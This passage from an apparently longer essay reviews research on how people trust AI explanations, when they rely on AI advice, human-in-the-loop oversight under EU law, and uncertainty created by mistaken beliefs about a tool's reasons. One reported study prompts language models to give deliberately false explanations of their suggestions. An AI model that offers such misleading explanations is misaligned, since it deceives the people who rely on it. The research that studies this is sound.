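What people believe about why a system gave its answer may also affect how willing they are to rely on it next time. They can lose trust because they disagree with the answer or with what they think the reason was, and most experiments vary only one of these.

### Disagreeing with the answer or with the reason

Suppose the doctor in the invented case thinks a film shows clear lungs, but the tool flags it, and she doesn't yet know the final diagnosis. Suppose also that she is right on 80% of films and the tool on 90%, and that their mistakes are independent. When they agree, the tool is right 97% of the time, because both are right on 72% of films and both are wrong on 2% (72 ÷ 74). When they disagree, the tool is right only 69% of the time, because it alone is right on 18% of films and she alone is right on 8% (18 ÷ 26). So she can reasonably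 trust this flag less than the tool's flags in general, although the tool is still more likely to be right than she is.

Now suppose she agrees that the patient has pneumonia, but learns that the tool responded to the portable scanner. She has no new reason to doubt this diagnosis, but the flag supports it less than she thought, because the tool would have flagged the film whatever the lungs looked like. She also has reason to doubt the tool's next flag. However, her trust depends on what she believes the tool responded to. If she thinks it responded to the shadow, she will go on trusting it.

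In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) separated disagreement with an AI's advice from disagreement with its reasons. They gave 121 people eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work, and used a questionnaire to work out which option best fit each person's values. Participants then read replies from three AI advisors. One recommended the option that fit the participant's values and appealed to those values, one recommended the same option for other reasons, and one appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite option.

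When participants chose which advisor to ask, 40% of their choices went to the one that shared only their values. That was 10.1 percentage points more than for the advisor that shared only their decision, and 8.3 points more than for the one that shared both. People may have wanted to hear the case against their view from someone who cared about the same things. When they considered using the advisors for new tasks, their preference shifted towards the one that shared both. They wanted no advisor at all in 12% of choices about consulting one, and in 38% of choices about letting one act on their behalf.

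The choice of whom to ask is therefore a poor measure of trust. The questionnaire may also have misjudged which option some participants preferred. People probably care most about reasons in moral dilemmas. *Position* (2026) suggests that users may not care whether an AI thinks as they do when it predicts the weather, but that some want it to act for the right reasons in ethical matters.

### When the AI contradicts a person's own judgement

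*When AI advice agrees or disagrees with human judgment* (Haoqun Yang, 2026) reports four experiments with a total of 859 physical education teachers, coaches and senior students. Participants judged a hypothetical situation, such as a risk of sports injury, and then saw an AI recommendation that agreed or disagreed with them.

In the first experiment, average trust was 5.42 among people whose judgement the AI supported and 4.31 among those it contradicted. The difference is about one standard deviation (d = 1.061), which is large for a psychology experiment. The second experiment found a similar drop in a different scenario. The third focused on participants' confidence that they could reach a workable decision with the AI's help. Disagreement lowered this confidence too, so people who trust an AI less after a disagreement don't necessarily trust themselves more.

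The fourth experiment, with 243 people, gave half of the participants a rationale along with the recommendation. The table shows their average trust.

| | AI agreed | AI disagreed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rationale | 5.260 | 4.448 | −0.811 |
| Rationale | 5.238 | 5.056 | −0.182 |

The rationale made almost no difference when the AI agreed with the participant. When the AI disagreed, trust was about 0.6 points higher with a rationale than without one. The remaining difference of −0.182 could be due to chance, because its 95% interval runs from −0.443 to 0.079.

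Yang warns against concluding that designers should add rationales to protect trust. The scenarios had no established right answer, so the experiments can't show whether keeping or losing trust was the better response. Trust that holds steady after a disagreement may be appropriate if the AI is right, but it may lead to overreliance if the AI is wrong. People who lost trust may have been sensibly cautious.

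The results show that a rationale can support trust without reporting any system's reasons. The recommendations were part of the experiment and did not come from a working AI, so there was no process for the rationale to describe. Participants who thought the rationale told them how an AI had assessed the situation were mistaken, yet their trust was higher.

The evidence has other weaknesses. Yang did not preregister the experiments, and the surviving records don't show how participants were assigned to groups or whether some took part more than once. In the first experiment, participants rated how far the AI agreed with them before they rated their trust, which may have drawn attention to the conflict. Asking for one judgement can change the next, an effect that quantum models of delegation are designed to predict.

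### Two paths from explanations to mistakes

Explanations do some good by exposing a system's errors, but they may undo part of that good if they also make the system seem more competent. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), looked for both effects among 200 people who judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more than \$15,000. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. Of the 200, 102 also saw a SHAP explanation, which showed how much each feature of the car had contributed to the recommendation. The AI was a real model with 98% accuracy, but the researchers altered its input data so that half of its recommendations in the experiment were wrong.

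The main outcome was how often people switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, which I call a harmful switch.

On average, participants made 1.0 harmful switches and 0.6 helpful ones, in which they replaced a wrong answer with the AI's right one. After the 12 cars, they rated how well they understood the AI's reasoning, how competent it was and how responsible it was for the outcome.

Matschak and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to these ratings. People who saw explanations felt they understood the AI somewhat better (coefficient 0.192). The table shows how this feeling of understanding was linked to harmful switches. A positive coefficient means that two measures rose together with the others held constant. The effect of an indirect path is the product of its two links.

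| Path | First link | Second link | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding → harmful switches | | | −0.255 |
| Understanding → trust in the AI's competence → harmful switches | 0.796 | 0.265 | 0.211 |
| Understanding → responsibility placed on the AI → harmful switches | 0.664 | 0.327 | 0.217 |
| Total | | | 0.173 |

People who felt they understood the AI better tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and both were linked to more harmful switches. Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who felt they understood it better made fewer harmful switches. The increase linked to trust and responsibility together was larger than this decrease, so overall, people who felt they understood the AI better made more harmful switches.

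Only whether people saw explanations was randomly assigned, so the paths in the table are correlations. People rated the AI after the task, and those who had often followed it may have rated it as competent because that made sense of their own choices. Feelings of understanding and trust were also so highly correlated (0.774) that their effects are hard to separate. The randomized comparison is inconclusive because seeing explanations had correlations of only 0.097 with trust and 0.105 with harmful switches, and with 200 people either could be due to chance.

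Matschak and colleagues emphasise that they found reliable paths to harmful switches but none to helpful ones. However, the total effect of perceived understanding on both kinds of switch was almost the same, at 0.173 and 0.174. The simplest reading is that people who felt they understood the AI followed it more often, whether or not it was right. The ratings measured only whether people felt they understood the AI, so someone who confidently believed a false rationalisation would have scored highly.

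### How sure the model is and how sure it sounds

Users of language models usually have to judge from the text how likely an answer is to be right, although the model's own calculations contain better information. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured a model's confidence by the probability it gave to its chosen answer, or to the statement that its answer was true. They then showed people the answers with explanations, but without the probabilities, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The experiments involved 301 people and three models that are now old: GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o.

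One way to compare the two kinds of confidence is to pick a right answer and a wrong answer at random, and see how often the right one has the higher confidence. By chance, this would happen half the time.

| Model | Model's confidence favours the right answer | People's confidence favours the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.1% | 58.9% |
| PaLM2 | 74.6% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o | 78.1% | 59.2% |

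People also generally overestimated how often the models were right. This may be partly because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. But that doesn't explain why people were so much worse than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones on the same questions.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which answers were right. Phrases such as "I am not sure" also affected their confidence. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's confidence, people's judgements of the answers were more accurate. This was a simulation based on existing responses. Participants' own answers to the questions did not become more accurate, probably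 because they knew too little to replace an answer they doubted.

The confidence gap is a narrower problem than a mismatch about reasons, since a person could know exactly how sure a model was and still not know why. But it shows the same difficulty, because the explanation left out useful information the model had about its answer, and people based their trust on the explanation.

### Rating a deliberately false explanation

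In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters using AI assistants to write headlines. Participants saw 11 styles of response from language models. Some included an explanation of the suggested headline, and for others the researchers had told the model to give a false explanation. Participants rated each response separately, including how much they agreed with the statement "I trust this assistant". The average trust rating was close to 4 out of 5, with no significant difference between the styles (p = 0.60).

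When the same people ranked responses side by side, they placed false explanations below ordinary ones but above responses with no explanation, only a claim that the model had thought carefully.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that people may spot misleading explanations when they can compare them, but are poor at it when they see only one. The second conclusion matters more in practice, because a doctor or manager normally sees one explanation. But a lack of significant differences doesn't prove that trust was equal. The researchers also assumed that the ordinary explanations were faithful, without checking what had caused the headlines. Participants couldn't check either, so their rankings must have reflected something in the text, such as an irrelevant remark. A false explanation that was as relevant and well written as a true one might have ranked just as high.

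### Does trust follow the reasons or the account of them?

Other experiments also suggest that people respond to the account. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, 

published in 2025, participants knew that the AI lacked a crucial piece of information about each case. They agreed with it 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% when they saw brief reasoning and 81.7% when they saw extensive reasoning. The reasoning couldn't supply the missing information, but it still made people more likely to go along with the AI. Unlike in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, its length made no difference.

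*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that people tended to choose explanations with quotations and overlapping words, while coherent reasoning and a good grasp of the question were strong signs that an answer was right. This evidence is correlational, so explanations with quotations may have differed in other ways. But it fits Palod and colleagues' finding that people felt best informed by arguments that had played no part in producing the answer.

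Trust ratings don't always predict what people do. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), developers reported the most trust when they saw full explanations, but agreed with the AI most often when they saw only brief feedback. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, reports a correlation of 0.425 between trust and following the AI's advice across all participants, but negative correlations within each of its three groups. Unless one of the signs is a mistake, the positive overall correlation must come from differences between the groups, so it isn't evidence that a person who trusts the AI more is more likely to follow it.

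*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments in which learning whether the AI was right had a clearer effect than explanations. The 1,511 participants predicted whether couples who had met at speed-dating events would want a second date, then revised their predictions after seeing an AI's. Explanations of which factors influenced the AI's predictions did not reliably move people closer to them, but learning the true outcome after each case did. Ahn and colleagues call this movement behavioural trust, although it measures reliance. Neither explanations nor feedback improved accuracy much. Ahn and colleagues also cite research by Lu and Yin, who found that people with little feedback judge a model's reliability by how often it agrees with them.

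On this evidence, people's trust depends on agreement, how good the explanation seems and the results they can see. The experiments by Yang and by Steyvers and colleagues support the first two most directly, because they varied what people saw. None of these experiments changed a system's actual reasons while keeping its answers and explanations the same. Such a change would not alter trust, because a system's actual reasons can affect trust only through something the user sees, such as a faithful explanation or a mistake. In the invented hospital, doctors would therefore lose trust sooner over flags on healthy patients than over missed shadows, which are harder to notice.

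## What happens when someone must justify the decision to others?

A doctor who acts on a flag from an AI tool may later have to give her reasons to the patient, a colleague or a court. Organisations often involve people in these decisions partly because they can answer questions about them, which most AI tools can't do. But if the doctor has misunderstood the tool, she will pass the misunderstanding on to everyone who relies on her explanation.

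### Nine reasons to put a person in the loop

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) found in *Humans in the Loop* that lawmakers who want a person in the loop rarely say what that person should do. They also drew up the list of nine roles that Humr and colleagues later adopted. The table lists these roles and adds whether a person needs to know the system's reasons to fill each one.

| Role | Purpose | Need to know the system's reasons |
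|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors, adjust to the situation, counter bias | Often helpful, to see where the system will fail |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system in an emergency | Little, if the failure is obvious |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Yes, for any claim about why the system gave its output |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the people affected | Little |
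| Accountability | Bear liability or blame | None to take the blame, but some to deserve it |
| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something, or represent human values | None |
| Friction | Slow decisions down | None |
| Warm body | Preserve a job | None |
| Interface | Link the system to its users | Depends on what users ask |

One person often fills several roles at once. Corrective work includes spotting plain mistakes and noticing when a sound recommendation doesn't fit the case. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that estimates a treatment's risk assuming that blood transfusions are available, when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who would refuse one. Justificatory work helps the people affected decide whether to accept or contest a decision.

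Catching errors can conflict with having to justify decisions. An experienced doctor may sense that a film the system flagged is normal before she can say why. If her job is only to catch errors, she should act on that impression as long as such impressions have usually been right. If she must also defend each decision in writing, she may follow the flag, because a flag and a faint shadow are easier to defend than an impression. A fluent reason can also make other people less likely to question a wrong recommendation.

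Crootof and colleagues warn that adding a person could make a decision look more legitimate even if her justification is inaccurate. They cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. Ideally, they write, the person would understand and explain the algorithm's basis for its recommendation. Otherwise, they regard her explanation as little more than an after-the-fact rationalisation.

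That standard is too strict for some explanations. A doctor who says she diagnosed pneumonia because of the shadow may be giving her true reason, even if the tool responded to something else. She misleads people if she adds that the tool flagged the film for the same reason, or if she leaves out that she would not have made the diagnosis without the flag.

### Police staff who explained predictions they could not inspect

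Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva (2022), in *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, studied people whose job was to make an algorithm's predictions meaningful to others. The Dutch police had built a system to predict where and when crimes such as burglary and car theft were likely to happen, and each week it coloured the riskiest squares on a map. Police managers didn't use the map themselves. Intelligence officers, who until then had mostly searched databases for colleagues, had to turn it into advice. Evaluators of an early trial also wanted the officers to work out why the system predicted each crime.

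*Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (Waardenburg, 2021), the dissertation that contains a version of the study, reports 33 formal interviews and 565 hours of observation between October 2016 and April 2019. Waardenburg worked alongside the intelligence officers at one city police station and eventually did some of their tasks herself.

At first the officers copied every prediction into a long list, which the managers found hard to use. The officers then asked the data scientists what the predictions were based on. One officer said that even the top three factors would help. The data scientists sent a list of all the variables in the system but did not say which ones mattered for a given prediction.

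Another officer explained why this was a problem. If the system predicted burglaries because many had happened in the area before, he would recommend patrols. If it predicted them because the residents were wealthy, he would recommend warning them and getting them to improve their locks. An officer who guessed the wrong reason could therefore recommend the wrong response to a correct prediction.

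The officers did not have the system's reasons, so they supplied their own. They searched police databases and asked patrol officers about the neighbourhoods, then added details such as outdated locks, a nearby rehabilitation centre for ex-convicts or the names of possible suspects. They also deleted predictions that made no sense to them, such as a burglary prediction when there had been no burglaries the week before. A typical list shrank from about 28 time slots to five and from about 56 locations to two. The managers found the edited lists much more useful and gave the officers a regular place in their meetings.

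The details may well have been true, but the officers didn't know whether they had anything to do with the predictions. Deleting the puzzling predictions also made the system look more sensible than it was. Managers mainly saw predictions the officers could explain, so they had little chance to notice that the system worked differently from the explanations.

The officers eventually stopped translating the predictions. They had a spreadsheet tool built to summarise past crimes, and they based their advice on its summaries and their own judgement. Sometimes they checked afterwards whether the system's predictions matched. They presented one slide of advice without its sources, and the managers usually followed it. The head of the intelligence department told his staff to keep the choice of tools away from the managers, who never noticed the change. One manager still praised the system for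 giving direction to police work.

Burglaries in the area fell by 47% in a year. The managers gave the algorithm much of the credit, though Waardenburg notes that burglars may have moved on to other crimes. The study has no comparison that could show whether the system or the officers predicted crime better, but it does show that managers can credit an algorithm with advice that people largely wrote.

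Waardenburg describes the system as opaque even to its developers, which is surprising because it used logistic regression. This method adds up weighted features, much like the linear score for X-rays, and then converts the total into a probability. Software could have listed the features that contributed most to each prediction. Such a list would have been better than guessing, though the officers would have had to read it carefully, because there were 47 features and some of them, such as the numbers of male and female residents, probably rise and fall together.

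The system often predicted burglaries in the morning, and the officers themselves found a likely cause. In the crime reports, they saw that victims who had been out all day gave a period such as 8:00 to 18:00, and they concluded that the system counted these burglaries as happening at 8:00. This was useful for understanding the system's reasons, but the data scientists insisted that their method was the only scientifically proven one.

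### Radiologists who checked results that came without reasons

In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied professionals who were accountable for their own decisions. Over ten months from January 2019, they spent more than 500 hours observing 40 radiologists at a large US teaching hospital and documented over 1,000 diagnoses. The radiologists worked in three departments. One diagnosed lung cancer from CT scans, another diagnosed breast cancer from mammograms, and the third assessed bone age from X-rays.

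The radiologists formed an opinion before they looked at the AI's results, which came without explanations. In all three departments, the results often differed from the radiologists' opinions and made them less certain. Only the lung radiologists regularly took the results into account. The others mostly ignored them or accepted them without much thought.

When the AI's findings differed from their own, the lung radiologists went back to the scan. They zoomed in on the spot it had marked, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and looked at older scans. For one radiologist, the AI marked three possible nodules (small spots that may be cancerous) that he had not expected. He rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Another radiologist dismissed two marks as parts of bones that can look like nodules.

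None of this showed them why the AI had marked a spot. One radiologist asked how the tool could distinguish a nodule from another spot, and had no way to find out. The radiologist who dismissed the two marks could be right about the patient even if wrong that the tool had mistaken bone for a nodule. As in the maze experiments, people could correct the AI because they had other evidence to check it against.

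*Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that designers should let medical practitioners understand how a model arrives at its recommendations so that they can engage with it critically. What happened in the lung department suggests that practitioners can sometimes do this without that understanding. A CT scan gives a radiologist many thin slices to explore, while a mammogram or an ordinary X-ray gives her less. Lebovitz and colleagues noticed this difference, but the departments also had different tasks and tools, so the study can't isolate its effect. Observations of this kind also can't show whether the lung diagnoses became more accurate.

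The radiologists' conclusions went into their final reports. A lung radiologist could defend her conclusion honestly by pointing to the scan, without claiming to know the AI's reasons. A radiologist who had accepted a result without much thought would have had less to say if asked why.

### What a later reviewer can check

The doctor in the invented case writes in the patient's file that the tool flagged the film because of a shadow in the left lung. A colleague reviewing the file looks at the film, finds the shadow and approves the decision. The shadow he checked is a reason for the diagnosis, but it did not cause the tool to flag the film. He may also repeat the doctor's mistake of treating the flag as a second opinion on the shadow.

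Reviewing more files won't reveal the mistake if the hospital reviews only the flags that doctors accepted. The tool flagged 75 of the 100 films taken after the hospital began using portable scanners for healthier patients, and 30 of those 75 had a shadow. Suppose doctors accepted these 30 flags and dismissed the other 45. A reviewer of the accepted flags would find a shadow every time and conclude that the tool responds to shadows. The evidence against this is in the 45 dismissed flags and the three films with a shadow that the tool did not flag. The reviewer would have a better chance of finding this evidence if doctors recorded what they saw on each film separately from why they thought the tool had flagged it.

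The file also affects who gets the blame. People in experiments placed some responsibility on the AI, but an investigator who reads the doctor's note will see what looks like the doctor's independent judgement. Crootof and colleagues describe how people can be held liable for systems they had little power to control. In 2017 the US destroyer John McCain collided with another ship and ten sailors died. The captain had switched an error-prone navigation system to manual without knowing that this removed safeguards, and the screen used very small type to show which station was steering. The Navy charged him with homicide, then paid to install a modified version of the system on its other destroyers. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) calls such blame "scapegoating" and argues that failures in human-in-the-loop arrangements are often outside the person's control.

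### What European law asks for

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers both correction and explanation. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. These abilities mainly help overseers correct the system. Article 14 mentions tools for interpreting outputs, but it doesn't require the system's reasons for each output or the overseers' own reasons. Telling doctors that a triage tool is unreliable on portable films would serve Article 14's purpose better than giving them a heat map they might misread.

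Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision about them. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, and the person must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask for the main elements of the decision and the role the system played in it. The main elements would normally include the decision-maker's reasons. It is less clear whether the system's role includes the system's own reasons. If a loan officer refused a loan because of a low credit score, the bank might say only that the score counted heavily against the applicant. That answer would not tell her why the score was low, which is what she most needs to know.

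According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an EU amending law known as the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which would probably include the X-ray tool. Article 14 follows these dates. Article 86 is in a different chapter and originally applied from 2 August 2026, so it is less clear whether the Omnibus postponed it too. Even if it didn't, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and people may find it hard to use before the rules that define those systems apply. It also covers only the listed uses, which include emergency patient triage but not medical devices in general, so the patient in the invented case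 might have no right under it.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Court of Justice of the EU has gone further towards requiring the system's own reasons. In case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

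The court's suggestion is close to the counterfactual test for a system's reasons. The word "actually" also rules out a plausible story about why such customers are usually refused credit. But a company can choose which changes to report. It could truthfully say that a higher income would have led to approval and not mention that a different address would have too.

This right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that a score can itself be such a decision if another company relies on it heavily. The right therefore still applies when a person merely approves the score, but it might not apply if a loan officer seriously reconsiders the application. If it doesn't, the customer would have to rely on the less definite wording of Article 86 to learn the system's reasons.

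The GDPR also lets people ask for human intervention in an automated decision. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* points out that there is no guidance on how to judge the quality of that review. French administrative law, as Crootof and colleagues describe it, comes closest to requiring both kinds of reasons, because the official must be able to explain the basis for the algorithm's recommendation. The intelligence officers in the Dutch study could not have done this with the information they had.

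### Whether people can do what the rules expect

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies and argues that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, because they follow wrong recommendations, override right ones and often can't tell the difference. Green also sees a contradiction in asking people to check systems that governments adopted to improve on human judgement. He argues that such policies legitimise faulty algorithms and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the people who use them.

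Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and seize their wages and tax refunds without human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found errors in 93% of these cases, compared with 44% of cases that a person had reviewed. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so review may not account for the whole difference. The 44% error rate also shows that a reviewer may provide little protection. But if review prevented even some errors, removing it because people are imperfect would have been a mistake.

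Crootof and colleagues have a better reply. They would regulate the whole system of people and machines instead of just adding a person. Lawmakers would decide what role the person should fill and make sure she has the information, time and authority for it. The lung radiologists had their own opinion, a detailed scan and the authority to overrule the AI, and they were willing to spend extra time on its results. Article 14 partly follows this approach by requiring designs that make oversight possible. Its requirement that overseers stay aware of overreliance is weaker, since knowing about a bias doesn't necessarily prevent it.

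This reply accepts much of Green's criticism. Green proposes that before agencies use an algorithm, they should have to show evidence that people can oversee it and submit that evidence to public review. That burden of proof seems right, especially when the person has to justify decisions as well as correct them. More time and authority would have helped the Dutch intelligence officers check the predictions, but they still could not have explained them truthfully, because nobody could tell them which factors had mattered. An agency could test whether staff can explain an output by asking them what change to a case would have altered it, and then making that change.

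## What uncertainty does the mismatch add?

A hospital that lets a doctor overrule an AI tool needs some idea of what she will do with its flags. In 2024 Humr and colleagues argued that her attempts to make sense of the tool make this harder to predict. Their argument has four steps:

- People have to make sense of the outputs that AI systems give them.
- The way people reason about a case differs from the way the machine arrives at its output.
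- When the two conflict, people become uncertain, and their decisions become harder to predict.
- Ordinary models of decision making can't capture this uncertainty, so researchers need new ones.

Two of the three researchers had argued part of this before. In *A Probabilistic Perspective of Human-Machine Interaction*, Canan, Demir and Kovacic (2022) concluded that interacting with a machine can increase a person's mental uncertainty.

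### A car that brakes unexpectedly

Humr and colleagues' main example, from 2024, is a car whose driver-assistance system brakes, accelerates or steers when the driver doesn't expect it. She may just lack information. If the sensors picked up an obstacle she can't see, for example, she can look for it or the car can display a warning. But Humr and colleagues think she could know everything about the system and still be uncertain, because she can't consider her own view of the road and the system's view at the same time. They call the resulting gap between the person and the AI a rational prediction deviation.

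They also describe a general case, in which a person leans strongly towards option A and an AI then recommends option B. If her judgement depends on which view she considers first, the views are "incompatible" and a deviation arises. For instance, an AI may label a vehicle in an image as a school bus when the person screening the image takes it for a military transport. She can reduce the deviation by asking how the AI justifies its output or by looking for more information. She doesn't have to eliminate it before deciding, and how much she tolerates will depend on her experience and the stakes.

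This definition requires the person and the AI to disagree about the answer, whereas a mismatch is a difference in reasons. The doctor in the invented case agrees with the flag, so she experiences no deviation, even though she is wrong about why the tool flagged the film. Another doctor might know that the tool responded to the portable scanner and disagree with the flag for that reason. She would experience a deviation without a mismatch. A rational prediction deviation is therefore closer to the disagreements in the trust experiments than to a false rationalisation that nobody has noticed.

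### Do people and machines reason so differently?

People don't always try to make sense of an AI's output. Some of the radiologists Lebovitz and colleagues observed ignored the AI's results or accepted them without much thought. But most people in the experiments so far did form some view of what the AI was doing, so this step of the argument is mostly sound.

Humr and colleagues contrast human judgement, which weighs whether the evidence is reasonable, with machine logic, which follows strict procedures. They claim that machine logic is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output unless someone updates the model. This is true of a triage tool with fixed weights, but a language model normally picks each next piece of text by a weighted random draw, so it can give different answers to the same question.

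In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), researchers had GPT-4.1 estimate how likely a learner was to get the next step of a problem right, and repeated the runs. The paper describes the correlation of about 0.77 between runs as high reliability, but on the usual interpretation, nearly a quarter of the variation in the estimates came from the run and not from the learner. *Blind Spots* (2026), which compares language models on computer tasks, accounts for variation between runs by having each model attempt a task repeatedly and reporting how often it succeeds.

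Developers can remove most of this randomness by setting the temperature to zero, but that wouldn't make a system predictable to its users. The invented triage tool always gives the same output for the same film, yet after the hospital changes how it uses its portable scanners, the doctor's rule predicts that output on only 52 of 100 films.

The other claim is that AI cannot reason counterfactually, that is, about how the world could have been different. Humr and colleagues repeated this claim in 2025, attributing it to *The Book of Why*, a 2018 book by Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie. MIT's *Reasoning skills of large language models are often overestimated* describes some evidence that supported this. Language models did well at arithmetic in base 10 but much worse in other bases, and they also did worse at chess problems in which researchers had slightly changed the starting positions. But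 worse performance doesn't show that the models can't reason counterfactually, and these results concern earlier models. In the more recent experiment by Mayne and colleagues, the models' explanations helped observers predict how the models would answer changed versions of a case. The claim is therefore too broad for language models, though it is fair for a tool that only labels X-rays.

The argument requires only that a person's explanation of an output differ from what caused it. With the portable scanner, the two differ whether or not the tool is deterministic or can reason about alternatives.

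### Whose uncertainty, and about what?

The claim that a mismatch "adds uncertainty" could mean several things. In the invented hospital, at least four kinds of uncertainty are involved.

| Uncertainty about | Who is uncertain | Example | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case | The doctor | Does this patient have pneumonia? | Another test |
| The system's next output | The doctor | Will the tool flag the next film? | Knowing the system's reasons |
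| The person's next decision | The hospital | Will she follow the flag? | Knowing what she believes about the tool |
| The person's own response | The doctor | She has not made up her mind about the flag | Making up her mind |

Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing information, and more information can reduce it. The uncertainty in the first three rows is mainly epistemic. Humr and colleagues also call uncertainty about what others will do "strategic uncertainty", which includes the doctor's uncertainty about the tool and the hospital's uncertainty about the doctor.

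The last row is an example of ontic uncertainty, a person's undecided state before anyone asks her for a judgement. If she is undecided, the hospital can't discover her answer by learning more about her, because she doesn't have one yet. In quantum models of thought, asking her for a judgement creates the answer.

In 2025 Humr and colleagues illustrated this with the story of Lisa, who finds a tick on herself after a hike. She searches online for Lyme disease late into the night and takes her red eyes for a symptom, although hours at a screen could also explain them. The researchers describe her belief that she is ill as swinging back and forth until a doctor tells her she doesn't have the disease.

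Lisa's story doesn't fit the definition of ontic uncertainty perfectly. In 2024 the researchers wrote that knowing more does not reduce this uncertainty, but Lisa's indecision ends when she learns the doctor's diagnosis. The useful distinction seems to be whether there is already an answer for someone else to find out. A hospital can ask a doctor with a settled but false view of the tool what that view is, but if she is still torn between two views, the question itself may lead her to choose one.

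### When the supposed cue stops working

A mismatch can make people less certain of a system's next output. Suppose a doctor works at two hospitals that use the same triage tool. She predicts its flags from shadows on the films, but the tool responds to signs of a portable scanner. At one hospital, the two cues are both present or both absent on 90% of films. At the other, this is true of only 50%. For simplicity, suppose these rates are the same for films with and without a shadow.

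Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an uncertainty of one bit, and an outcome that someone can predict with certainty has none. If the doctor's cue predicts the tool correctly with probability p, her uncertainty about its output is:

uncertainty = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

The doctor's uncertainty about the tool's output is 0.47 bits when p = 0.9 and 1 bit when p = 0.5. In the second case, she can predict the output no better by looking for a shadow than by tossing a coin. A colleague who knew the tool's reasons and could see the scanner signs would have no uncertainty at either hospital. The doctor's uncertainty is therefore epistemic and comes entirely from relying on the wrong cue.

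These figures assume that she knows how often her cue works. If she has worked only at the first hospital, she may still expect to be right 90% of the time when she starts at the second. She will then feel as certain as before, but the tool will surprise her more often. Information theory measures the surprise of an outcome as log₂(1 ÷ the probability she gave it). That is 0.15 bits when she is right and 3.32 bits when she is wrong, and at the second hospital each happens half the time.

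| | Cues agree on 90% of films | Cues agree on 50% of films |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the system's reasons | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the shadow and knows how often it works | 0.47 | 1 |
| Uses the shadow and expects to be right 90% of the time | 0.47 | 1.74 |

*Average surprise about the tool's output, in bits per film*

The last row is the most worrying, because the doctor doesn't feel the extra uncertainty. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites research in which bad advice from an AI cut people's accuracy by a factor of three but doubled their confidence. A false rationalisation can do more damage to someone who feels no conflict than to the people Humr and colleagues focus on, who feel torn between two views.

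She would eventually notice the surprises, though perhaps slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. The AI had a different fixed accuracy for each task. As people saw how it performed, they revised their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule would require. If the evidence justified lowering an estimate from 90% to 70%, they would typically lower it to about 80%.

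### From one answer to the next

People also use an AI's performance on one question to judge how it will do on another. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of such judgements. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, ranging from chemistry and law to tracking the positions of players in a football match.

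For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the answer to one did not change people's beliefs about the other. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained a small language model to find pairs that would, and used more of those pairs as the survey went on. Some participants explained their estimates with remarks such as "This question is just math, it should know". Such remarks express a theory about what is easy for computers, much like the doctor's theory that the tool looks for shadows.

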